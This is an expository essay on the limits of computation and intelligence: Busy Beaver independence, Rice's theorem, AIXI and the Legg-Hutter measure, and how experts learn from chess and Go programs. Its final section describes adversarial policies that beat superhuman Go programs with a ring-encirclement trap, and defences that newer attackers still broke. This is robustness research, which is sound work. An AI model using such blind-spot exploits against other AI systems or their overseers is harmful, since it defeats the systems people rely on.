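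In May 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson presented the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, which had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the smallest known example had 432. Four successively smaller machines followed between 11 and 21 October 2026, some found with ChatGPT, and the record is now 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to formalise the proof. ZFC therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215) or of any later Busy Beaver number. The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is between 6 and 215, and Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20.

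The rule table of the 215-state machine has 430 entries. Each needs one bit for the symbol, one for the direction and eight for the next state, so the table takes

430 × 10 = 4,300 bits,

or about 540 bytes. Even in fast memory with six transistors per bit, that is about 26,000 transistors. A budget of 10^14 transistors could hold nearly 4 billion copies of the table.

Yet this machine is comprehensible too. Its designers know exactly what it is searching for, and most mathematicians are confident that the search will never succeed. They can prove this if they add a stronger axiom to ZFC, such as one stating that certain enormous infinite sets exist. They then have to trust the new axiom, but this limitation concerns the foundations of mathematics more than the machine.

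### What a limited memory changes

All these results depend on an unlimited tape. A machine with 10^14 transistors doesn't have one, even if it is given a fixed amount of outside storage.

A machine that receives no input and no random numbers, and has n bits of memory in total, including its internal state and any outside storage, must either halt or start repeating within 2^n steps. It can be in at most 2^n configurations, and each determines the next. If it runs for 2^n steps without halting, it has passed through 2^n + 1 configurations, counting the first, so at least one must have occurred twice, and the machine will repeat the same loop forever.

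You can always find out whether a machine with finite memory halts by running two copies of it, one at twice the speed of the other. If the machine loops, the two copies will eventually be in the same configuration at the same moment, and if it halts, the fast copy will halt first. The method needs only about twice the machine's memory.

Running a machine with n bits of memory until it halts or repeats a state may take as many as 2^n steps. For 10^14 bits, that number has about 30 trillion digits. Even with 89 bits, a machine taking a billion steps a second can run for 19 billion years without repeating, which is longer than the age of the universe. A plain 89-bit counter does this, yet its behaviour is easy to understand.

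The same argument applies to the 215-state machine if its tape is limited. ZFC can then prove whether the machine finds a contradiction before it runs out of tape, because the complete record of a finite computation can serve as a proof of its result. The proof might be far too long for anyone to write down.

A machine that keeps receiving new questions need not repeat itself. But someone with unlimited time could still search all 2^n configurations and the steps between them to work out whether any sequence of questions would ever produce a particular response.

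### A random circuit

A designer who only wanted to baffle people could connect the transistors at random. Each of the 25 trillion available NAND gates could take its two inputs from randomly chosen gates, with all the gates updating together on every clock tick.

A small disturbance in this circuit tends to grow. A NAND gate turns off only when both its inputs are on, so if a fraction p of the gates is on, a gate will be off at the next tick with probability p². The fraction therefore settles where p = 1 − p², at about 0.62. Changing one input of a gate changes its output only if the other input is on, which happens 62% of the time. Each gate feeds two others on average, so one changed gate changes about 1.24 gates at the next tick. At that rate, the disturbance can reach a large part of the circuit within about 150 ticks, unless it dies out early.

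Such a circuit would be opaque and, in practice, unpredictable. It would also almost certainly be useless. On an exam with four options per question, it would do no better than guessing, and its chance of getting 100 questions right would be about 1 in 10^60. Its wiring may be the only explanation for why it gives one answer rather than another.

So the failure of every attempt to predict or explain a machine is not evidence of intelligence.

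### Is intelligence undecidable?

Some researchers have used the halting problem to argue that nobody can reliably recognise an intelligent machine. They rely on Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do.

Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program is brilliant. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P and, once P halts, answers questions as well as some known brilliant machine. The new program is brilliant if P halts, and otherwise never answers anything. The algorithm could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so it can't exist.

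In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox (2024) objects that intelligence depends on more than final answers. P might take longer than the age of the universe to finish, and few people would call the new program intelligent after such a wait. He imagines a ChatGPT that takes a year to write each reply.

Fox calls a trait "semantic" if every program that computes the same function shares it, however slowly it runs. He proves Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide semantic traits, apart from those that all machines or no machines have. He also proves that a trait with a time limit is never semantic, because adding pointless loops slows a program down without changing its answers. He conjectures that intelligence has a time limit. If so, Rice's theorem doesn't show that intelligence is undecidable, and a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and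 colleagues was wrong to conclude that it does.

Fox acknowledges that this removes one argument for undecidability without proving that intelligence is decidable. He offers another theorem that can prove some non-semantic traits undecidable, but it requires a machine that keeps the trait however much it is slowed down. No machine can do that if the trait has a time limit, so if his conjecture is right, this theorem can't settle the question either.

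A time limit alone doesn't make intelligence decidable if the questions can be any length. For any program P, we can write a second program that, given a question of L characters, first runs P for L steps. If P has halted by then, the second program prints nonsense; otherwise it answers brilliantly. The extra work is small enough to fit within a generous time limit. But the second program answers every question brilliantly only if P never halts, so an algorithm that could recognise programs that always answer brilliantly would again solve the halting problem.

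A finite exam with a fixed deadline avoids this difficulty. An examiner can put every question to the machine, stop it when time runs out and mark the answers. This works even for a Turing machine with an endless tape, because it can use only a finite part of the tape before the deadline. A finite exam is also a more sensible standard, because no human can read questions of unlimited length.

Fox assumes Turing machines with unlimited tape and asks for one algorithm that works on all of them. If the number of transistors is capped, an examiner with unlimited time could test every arrangement and learn whether K, the smallest number of transistors needed to beat the best human score, is at most 10^14. So the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular machine is superhuman on such an exam. It is harder to write an algorithm that tests whether people can understand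 the machine, because nobody has a mathematical definition of human understanding.

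## AIXI, the ideal agent, and whether intelligence has a ceiling

Intelligence, unlike human understanding, has a mathematical definition that many researchers take seriously. Under this definition, an ideal agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. A few sentences are enough to explain how AIXI works, but no machine can run it.

### Scoring every possible agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed ten informal definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1.

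The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

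The weights build in Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve more trust. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, then gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, all adapted from their examples:

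- **Switching.** The agent chooses up or down. In round k it earns 2^(−k) if its choice differs from the one before. An agent that always switches gets 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2.
- **Coins.** The agent guesses how many heads two fair coins will show, and a correct guess in round k earns 2^(−k). "One" is right half the time, so always guessing it earns 1/2 on average.
- **Slide.** The agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a reward of 2^(−k−4). It can also climb for nothing and slide down in the next round, which earns 2^(−k). Constant resting earns 1/16, while constant climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3.

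Suppose the programs for these environments are 3, 4 and 5 bits long, though real environments need longer ones. The table compares an agent that acts at random, one that maximizes only the next reward, and one that plans ahead. The last two already know the rules, but under the real measure they would have to learn them.

| Agent | Switching (weight 1/8) | Coins (weight 1/16) | Slide (weight 1/32) | Total score |
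|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Short-sighted | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Planner | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.104 |

The short-sighted agent does worse on the slide than the random one, but this barely affects its total because the slide has the smallest weight. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add less than 10^(−301) to the score. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence and give IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess. They also wonder whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms. So a high score doesn't guarantee superhuman ability at the things people care about.

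The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K depends on the programming language, too. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 100-bit shift changes a weight by a factor of 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make even AIXI behave very stupidly.

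Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011) describe it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. As a result, we don't know where humans fall on the scale.

### The agent with the highest score

Hutter presented the theory behind AIXI in his 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible and gives each environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it lowers the weight of environments that made the observation unlikely and drops those that ruled it out. It then works through every possible future for each action it could take, averages the rewards using the current weights, and picks the action with the highest average.

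Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes informally how AIXI would learn chess if its only feedback were the result of each game. At first it would make illegal moves and lose. It would soon learn which moves are legal, then which positions lead to defeat, and it would take longer to lose. Eventually it would either win a game by luck or guess that checkmating the opponent is good. Once it knew the goal, it would work out the best strategy and beat every grandmaster.

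No agent has a higher score than AIXI, but AIXI can still do worse than others in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Each "Yes" wins the note, until the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. An intelligent player would keep saying yes and die, while a very dim one might say no and survive.

No finite machine can run AIXI exactly. It would have to evaluate infinitely many environments, and no algorithm can calculate K for all of them. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result requires showing that no shorter program eventually produces it, and the halting problem rules out a general method for doing that.

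So people already understand the design of the most intelligent agent possible by this measure, but its individual decisions could still be hard to follow. The full reason for a chess move would be an average over infinitely many environments and might have no useful summary.

### Trying every program

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. Its user sets a maximum program length of l bits and a maximum time t per step. The machine writes out every string up to a certain length and looks for proofs that some program never overstates the reward it can expect. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are at most l bits long. At every step it runs each of them for time t. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward, and the machine takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a useless program could have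 its action chosen every time by giving an enormous estimate.

AIXItl does at least as well, judged by these estimates, as any program within the same limits that has such a proof. But there can be up to 2^l programs, so each step takes time of the order of t × 2^l. For l = 1,000 there are about 10^301 programs. Suppose that each needed only a single switching event. A machine making 10^23 switches a second would then need

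10^301 ÷ 10^23 = 10^278 seconds

to choose one action. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Even a kilogram of matter computing at the physical limit would need about 10^250 seconds. The search for proofs comes on top of this.

A thousand bits is only enough for 125 characters of text. The machine could try all programs of up to 76 bits in one second, and up to 135 bits in the age of the universe. Doubling the number of transistors would raise each limit by one bit.

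Brute force is therefore hopeless, but this isn't evidence against cleverer programs. Each program that AIXItl tries takes only time t. The factor of 2^l comes from having to try so many programs when the right one is unknown, and a machine that already had a good program could run it alone.

As Häggström argued against Husfeldt, people don't have to search blindly either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about search in general. Simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic problem, and progress comes from better assumptions and shortcuts that shrink the search. The paper, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, compares the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately explain how to build a modern engine.

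### The best program for a given machine

An ideal that ignores how long thinking takes is a poor guide for someone with a fixed number of transistors. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) give the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. They propose a different standard, bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if it performs best in a particular environment among all the programs a particular machine can run, with the time it spends thinking counted against it.

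I*(N), the best score that N transistors can reach, uses the same idea but lets the wiring vary as well as the program. Russell and Subramanian also showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. Nobody has shown how to do this for general intelligence.

They expected such programs to be unattractive in some cases. They agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had discussed how a philosophy department might choose its PhD students, that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating". This is a serious reason to think the best machine of 10^14 transistors would be hard to understand. AIXI is simple partly because it can use unlimited computation. A program that has to make the most of limited time might rely on thousands of special shortcuts, each useful in a few situations,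 with no common principle behind them. But designers don't need the best program, and one that is slightly worse but far easier to explain might still beat every human.

### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that computable predictors must be complex to be powerful, even if they have unlimited time and memory and so no need to economize. His predictors read a sequence of bits and guess the next bit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

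For any predictor, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what it guesses. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and then repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … defeats it every time. A program for the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is barely longer than the predictor. Therefore, a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

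The trick works on hardware too. An engineer could pass a machine's prediction through an inverter, which takes two transistors, and feed the result back as the next bit. The machine would be wrong every time if it used no randomness. So no machine of 10^14 transistors, however intelligent, can predict everything that a machine with two more transistors can produce.

Legg's other main result is that beyond some level of complexity, nobody can prove that a predictor is this powerful. Suppose we could prove from a set of axioms, for some very large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and then print the predictor. That program would need only a fixed number of instructions plus about log n bits to specify n, so the predictor would have a short description. But the first theorem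 requires its complexity to be about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimated that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Modern machine learning looks largely experimental, although his theorem isn't the reason.

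Yudkowsky replied in a 2008 essay, *Complexity and Intelligence*, that Kolmogorov complexity is a misleading guide to intelligence. It measures only the length of the shortest description, and a short program can produce intricate and capable things if it runs long enough.

Another of Legg's results supports this reply. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps, from some point on. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit with one that matches the bits so far. Any sequence that requires a complex predictor is therefore so slow to compute that nobody will ever see much of it.

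But the short predictor, like AIXItl, has the problem that it tries everything. Yudkowsky is right that intelligence doesn't need a long program if time is unlimited. With 10^14 transistors and limited time, stored knowledge can save a lot of computation, so a practical machine may need to be complex.

Something can be complex in this sense and still be comprehensible. A telephone directory has high Kolmogorov complexity because no short program could generate all its numbers, yet anyone can understand it. The second theorem doesn't rule out understanding either. It concerns proofs that a predictor will eventually learn to predict infinitely many endless sequences. Engineers could understand every part of a predictor, and test it on a finite exam, without having such a proof.

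### How far above humans is the ceiling?

If AIXI has the highest possible score, intelligence has an upper limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether this limit matters. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, it would matter a great deal, because people already play perfectly. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by exhaustive search is impractical, so players can keep getting better without reaching it.

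He also points out that whether intelligence looks bounded depends partly on the scale. If I is a score between 0 and 1, the formula 1/(1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10 and 0.999 into 1,000, with no upper limit. The agents are the same on both scales. It is more useful to ask what an agent with a slightly higher score can do that others can't, which we can't tell from the score alone.

Hutter doubted that people are already close to the ceiling on intelligence, but he couldn't rule it out. If they are, more advanced minds would differ from ours mainly in speed and information, and we could follow them with a slow-motion replay like Aaronson's. A low ceiling would make an incomprehensible intelligence much less likely.

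He also gave a reason to expect the opposite. Perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so a society of highly intelligent programs might eventually look like noise to people outside it. But an ordinary compressed file also looks random, and anyone with the right software can open it. A machine that uses its own compressed data must contain the means to decode it, and engineers can inspect the machine.

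The computer scientist Toby Walsh is more open to a nearby limit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) sees no reason to suppose that humans are close to the limits of intelligence, but "little reason" to think those limits must be far above us. Besides the laws of physics, he mentions limits that emerge from complex systems. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brains that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He was arguing against runaway growth in intelligence, but he still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

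Yampolskiy's 2017 argument that physical limits may be too distant to matter was a reply to Walsh, who had also warned of diminishing returns. Walsh argued that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system can never do more than double its intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that some shrinking improvements still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. This is correct, but the series grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Neither series is much help in assessing a fixed number of transistors, for which the best possible score is finite and the open question is how high it is.

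Neither offers evidence about where the ceiling is, but Walsh's own remarks make a limit just above human level seem unlikely. He says Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they thought, and that AI will probably teach them the same about their intelligence. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just below the highest level any machine could reach.

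Walsh also argued that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem, exactly or approximately. Genewein and colleagues accept that such limits exist but find them of little use for prediction. For example, no machine will play provably perfect chess, yet machines can play extremely well. To show that an important ability is out of reach, researchers would need to prove that even good approximations are too hard, and few such proofs exist.

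Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter scale as a rough guide rather than a test. They place human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and note that current models are already superhuman in many respects. AIXI is at the far end of the scale, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) lies between AGI and AIXI. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task, where the experts work on that single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010 and the system takes at most a tenth of the time. They think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs count.

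A machine with 10^14 transistors could not meet this standard just by doing more human-like thinking. Ten thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year would work 200 million hours in ten years. By Carlsmith's best guess about the brain, the 35-GPU machine could do the work of 140 people working around the clock. In the one year it would have, that comes to about 1.2 million hours, or roughly 1/160 of the experts' total. The machine would have to produce much better ideas than the experts, or think in a way that takes far less computation than a brain does.

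## Chess and Go programs and what experts can learn from them

In chess and Go, the better player wins, so nobody needs a theory of intelligence to see who is better. Programs have been stronger than the best humans at both games for years. Researchers can also show a program's moves to expert players and test whether the experts learn from them. Board games therefore provide the cleanest evidence about superhuman machines and how well people understand them.

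### How little hardware it takes

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points in eleven games. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The free program Stockfish is hundreds of points stronger, even on a phone. The 2023 iPhone 15 Pro has about 83 billion transistors, counting 19 billion in its main chip and one for each bit of its 8 gigabytes of memory, so 100 trillion transistors would be enough for about 1,200 of these phones.

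For chess, the smallest number of transistors that can beat the best human score, K, is therefore at most about 10^11. It is probably far lower, since a chess program needs only a small part of a phone. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that plays at grandmaster level with 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 10^14 transistors of memory could store about 23,000 copies of the network.

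Go needed much more hardware at first. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites a report that AlphaGo used 1,920 general-purpose processors and 280 GPUs. At 5 billion transistors per chip, a rough guess for hardware of that time, that is 11 trillion transistors, or about a tenth of the 100 trillion, not counting memory. Software has since improved so much that KataGo, today's strongest Go program, needs only a single gaming graphics card to play better than AlphaGo did in that match.

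### Move 37

AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who was winning, together with a search that tried out sequences of moves. The networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. One of its creators, quoted on Wikipedia, said "we have no idea what moves it will come up with".

The most famous of those moves was AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, the 37th move of the second game against Lee. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down towards the edge. Professionals avoided playing it so high because it lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory. Go Magic's *AlphaGo and Lee Sedol* reports that commentators at first took the move for a mistake and that Lee needed more than 12 minutes to answer it. Lee said afterwards that it had made him think about Go in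 a new light. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, found that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

Players now explain AlphaGo's move in ordinary Go terms, as giving up territory at the edge for influence over the centre. Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, calls it "a single creative play" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). A player can't learn from either description when such a trade is worth making. AlphaGo chose the move using its networks' estimates and a great many trial continuations, which nobody has reduced to a rule.

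A move that baffles an expert may also just be bad, so the expert's bafflement is weak evidence of a deep idea. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* describes how today's programs find mistakes and inefficient moves in games played by the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

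The network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a set of weights, v, one for each number in a list. Multiplying every number by its weight and adding up the results gives a position's score for that concept. They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search rated best with sequences that it had examined and rejected, and looked for weights that satisfied

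v · z⁺ > v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ is the list of numbers on the best line and z⁻ the list on a rejected one. They preferred solutions in which most of the weights were zero. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the best line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 against 3, so the second number may stand for something that the better line increases. For concepts about avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

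Real lists have up to 16,384 numbers, and this method produces many candidate concepts that are trivial or already familiar. To find advanced ones, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. For this they used a version that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and checked that it learned more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

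The last filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the patterns of numbers that the network produced for human games and for AlphaZero's games, and kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

All four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of rated players and had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, first trying to solve four puzzles per concept, then studying those puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

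| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. This suggests the lessons helped, but the evidence is weak. If the lessons had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would still be rises about one time in 18.

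The study also describes no control group, so each player's score can be compared only with that player's own earlier score. The test of the machine pupils was better, because the researchers also trained them on random positions. Grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero games might have improved as much, just by learning to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less prone to it, and they call the result a proof of concept.

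In one of their examples, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then moved it back to e3. The detour is worth the time it seems to waste, because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and several moves later White can give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. Any good player can follow this once somebody points it out.

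Describing what the positions in each group have in common is harder. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept that includes this bishop move involves exploiting weaknesses to improve the placement of the pieces, but they admit that this description may not capture it. The grandmaster who studied the concept scored none out of four before and two out of four after. If that gain was real, the grandmaster learned to use an idea that nobody can yet state properly, much as people learn grammar before they can explain it.

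The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers looked only for concepts that a simple weighted sum could represent, and kept only those that a machine could learn from examples. The discarded candidates may have been mostly noise, but some could have been real ideas that are much harder to teach.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov and colleagues could read human concepts such as control of the centre from the early layers of their grandmaster-level network with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". Accuracy may also fall because the last layers have to choose a move, and the network doesn't have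 to keep a fact about the centre in readable form once it has used it to do that.

### How professional Go changed

Go offers a much larger test, because professionals have had superhuman programs to study since 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Each move started with 100 points and lost one for every percentage point by which it lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's choice gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the move scored 97.

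The quality of Go play was nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Ordinary moves each improved a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than before. For novel moves, which first took a game into a sequence nobody had played before, the gain was about 1.1 points. If these gains added up over a player's first 30 moves, even the smaller one would raise the player's chance of winning by almost 20 percentage points.

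Players could have achieved this by memorising the machine's moves, so Shin and colleagues checked whether they had. They removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's best line showed it too. The improvement also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any previously recorded sequence.

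This last test is weaker than it looks, because a game can be new as a whole while one corner follows a sequence that both players know by heart. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, followed such a sequence against KataGo for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Memorised corner sequences could therefore account for some of the gain well after move 21, though they don't easily explain better replies to unexpected moves.

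Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work suggested that human learning from AI was concentrated there. A commenter on the essay *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* argues that play after move 60 hasn't improved, and that players copy the AI's openings without understanding them. Another replies that the opening may be where people can most easily understand the AI's ideas. If players had absorbed general principles, their later moves should have improved somewhat too, so the lack of improvement counts against the most optimistic reading.

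Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the standard corner sequences that Go players had refined over centuries. The most popular sequence of the AI era had almost never appeared before 2017 but soon made up 18.7% of all those played. The four most common sequences together rose from at most 13% to 37%. The strongest professionals changed their play the most, and Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves and only the best players can work out the reasons. That is plausible, but the study didn't test whether players understood the moves they adopted. Top players also have the most to gain from copying, and Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) reports that professionals now train to reproduce AI moves even when they don't understand the thinking behind them.

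Go professionals have learned from AI but still can't match it. Before his match with KataGo, Shin Jin-seo said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, as International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports. He started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game and won the next two. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Park Jung-sang, a professional player, said that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult.

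Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin Jin-seo said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with two stones. He also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A program that set traps for a human opponent might have been harder to beat from the same position.

### Perfect play without a plan

When only a few pieces are left on a chessboard, computers can play perfectly without learning anything. They use an endgame tablebase, a complete list of the positions with a given set of pieces and the result of each under best play. A program builds the list by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks every position that is already checkmate, then every position from which one move reaches such a mate, then those where every available move leads to a position the opponent wins, and so on. Any positions still unmarked when this process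 ends are draws.

Chess endgame tables are complete for up to seven pieces, including the kings. The most compact widely used set takes about 18 terabytes, while 10^14 transistors can store 12.5 terabytes. A full game starts with 32 pieces, so a table covering all of chess could not fit in that many transistors.

Some of the wins take hundreds of moves. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reported a record win of 243 moves, and the longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position in which White needs 273 moves just to reach a clearly winning position. The pieces appear to move at random, and grandmasters can't say what most of the winning side's moves are meant to achieve.

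A programmer can explain in a paragraph the backward method that produced these lines, and can prove that it is correct. Each move also has a complete reason, namely that it wins against every possible defence, and every alternative takes longer or fails. But that reason may involve billions of positions, and a player wants a shorter one. If no shorter reason exists, the line would be impossible to understand, but there would be no superior understanding behind it, because the tablebase stores only results and has no plan.

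A shorter reason may still exist. The tablebase always picks the fastest win, even if a slower one would follow a much clearer pattern, so some of the apparent chaos comes from minimizing the number of moves. People have also learned from simpler tablebases. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against Ken Thompson's tablebase, which defended with a rook. He could have won in 31 moves, but the tablebase's defence confused him and he failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again and won on the 50th move.

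Neural networks can be used to look for hidden patterns in a table, because a network far smaller than the table can play well only if such patterns make the table compressible. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured how often Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, made mistakes in endings with three and four pieces. Similar tests on the longest seven-piece wins could show whether those contain patterns too. If a small network played them well, there would be patterns left for people to discover.

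### Losing to a bad player

Superhuman programs still make mistakes. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against a solver on a set of Go positions that a computer could solve exactly. Lee Sedol's one win over AlphaGo, in the fourth game, came after his move 78 hit what Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo* calls the system's blind spot.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a much larger blind spot. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, though it played poorly enough for ordinary amateurs to beat. In its most effective attack, it let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounded KataGo's ring. KataGo misjudged the ring as safe until it was too late. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs.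 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without computer help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They trained the program on hand-built examples of the trap, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, and most of the new attacks were versions of the ring.

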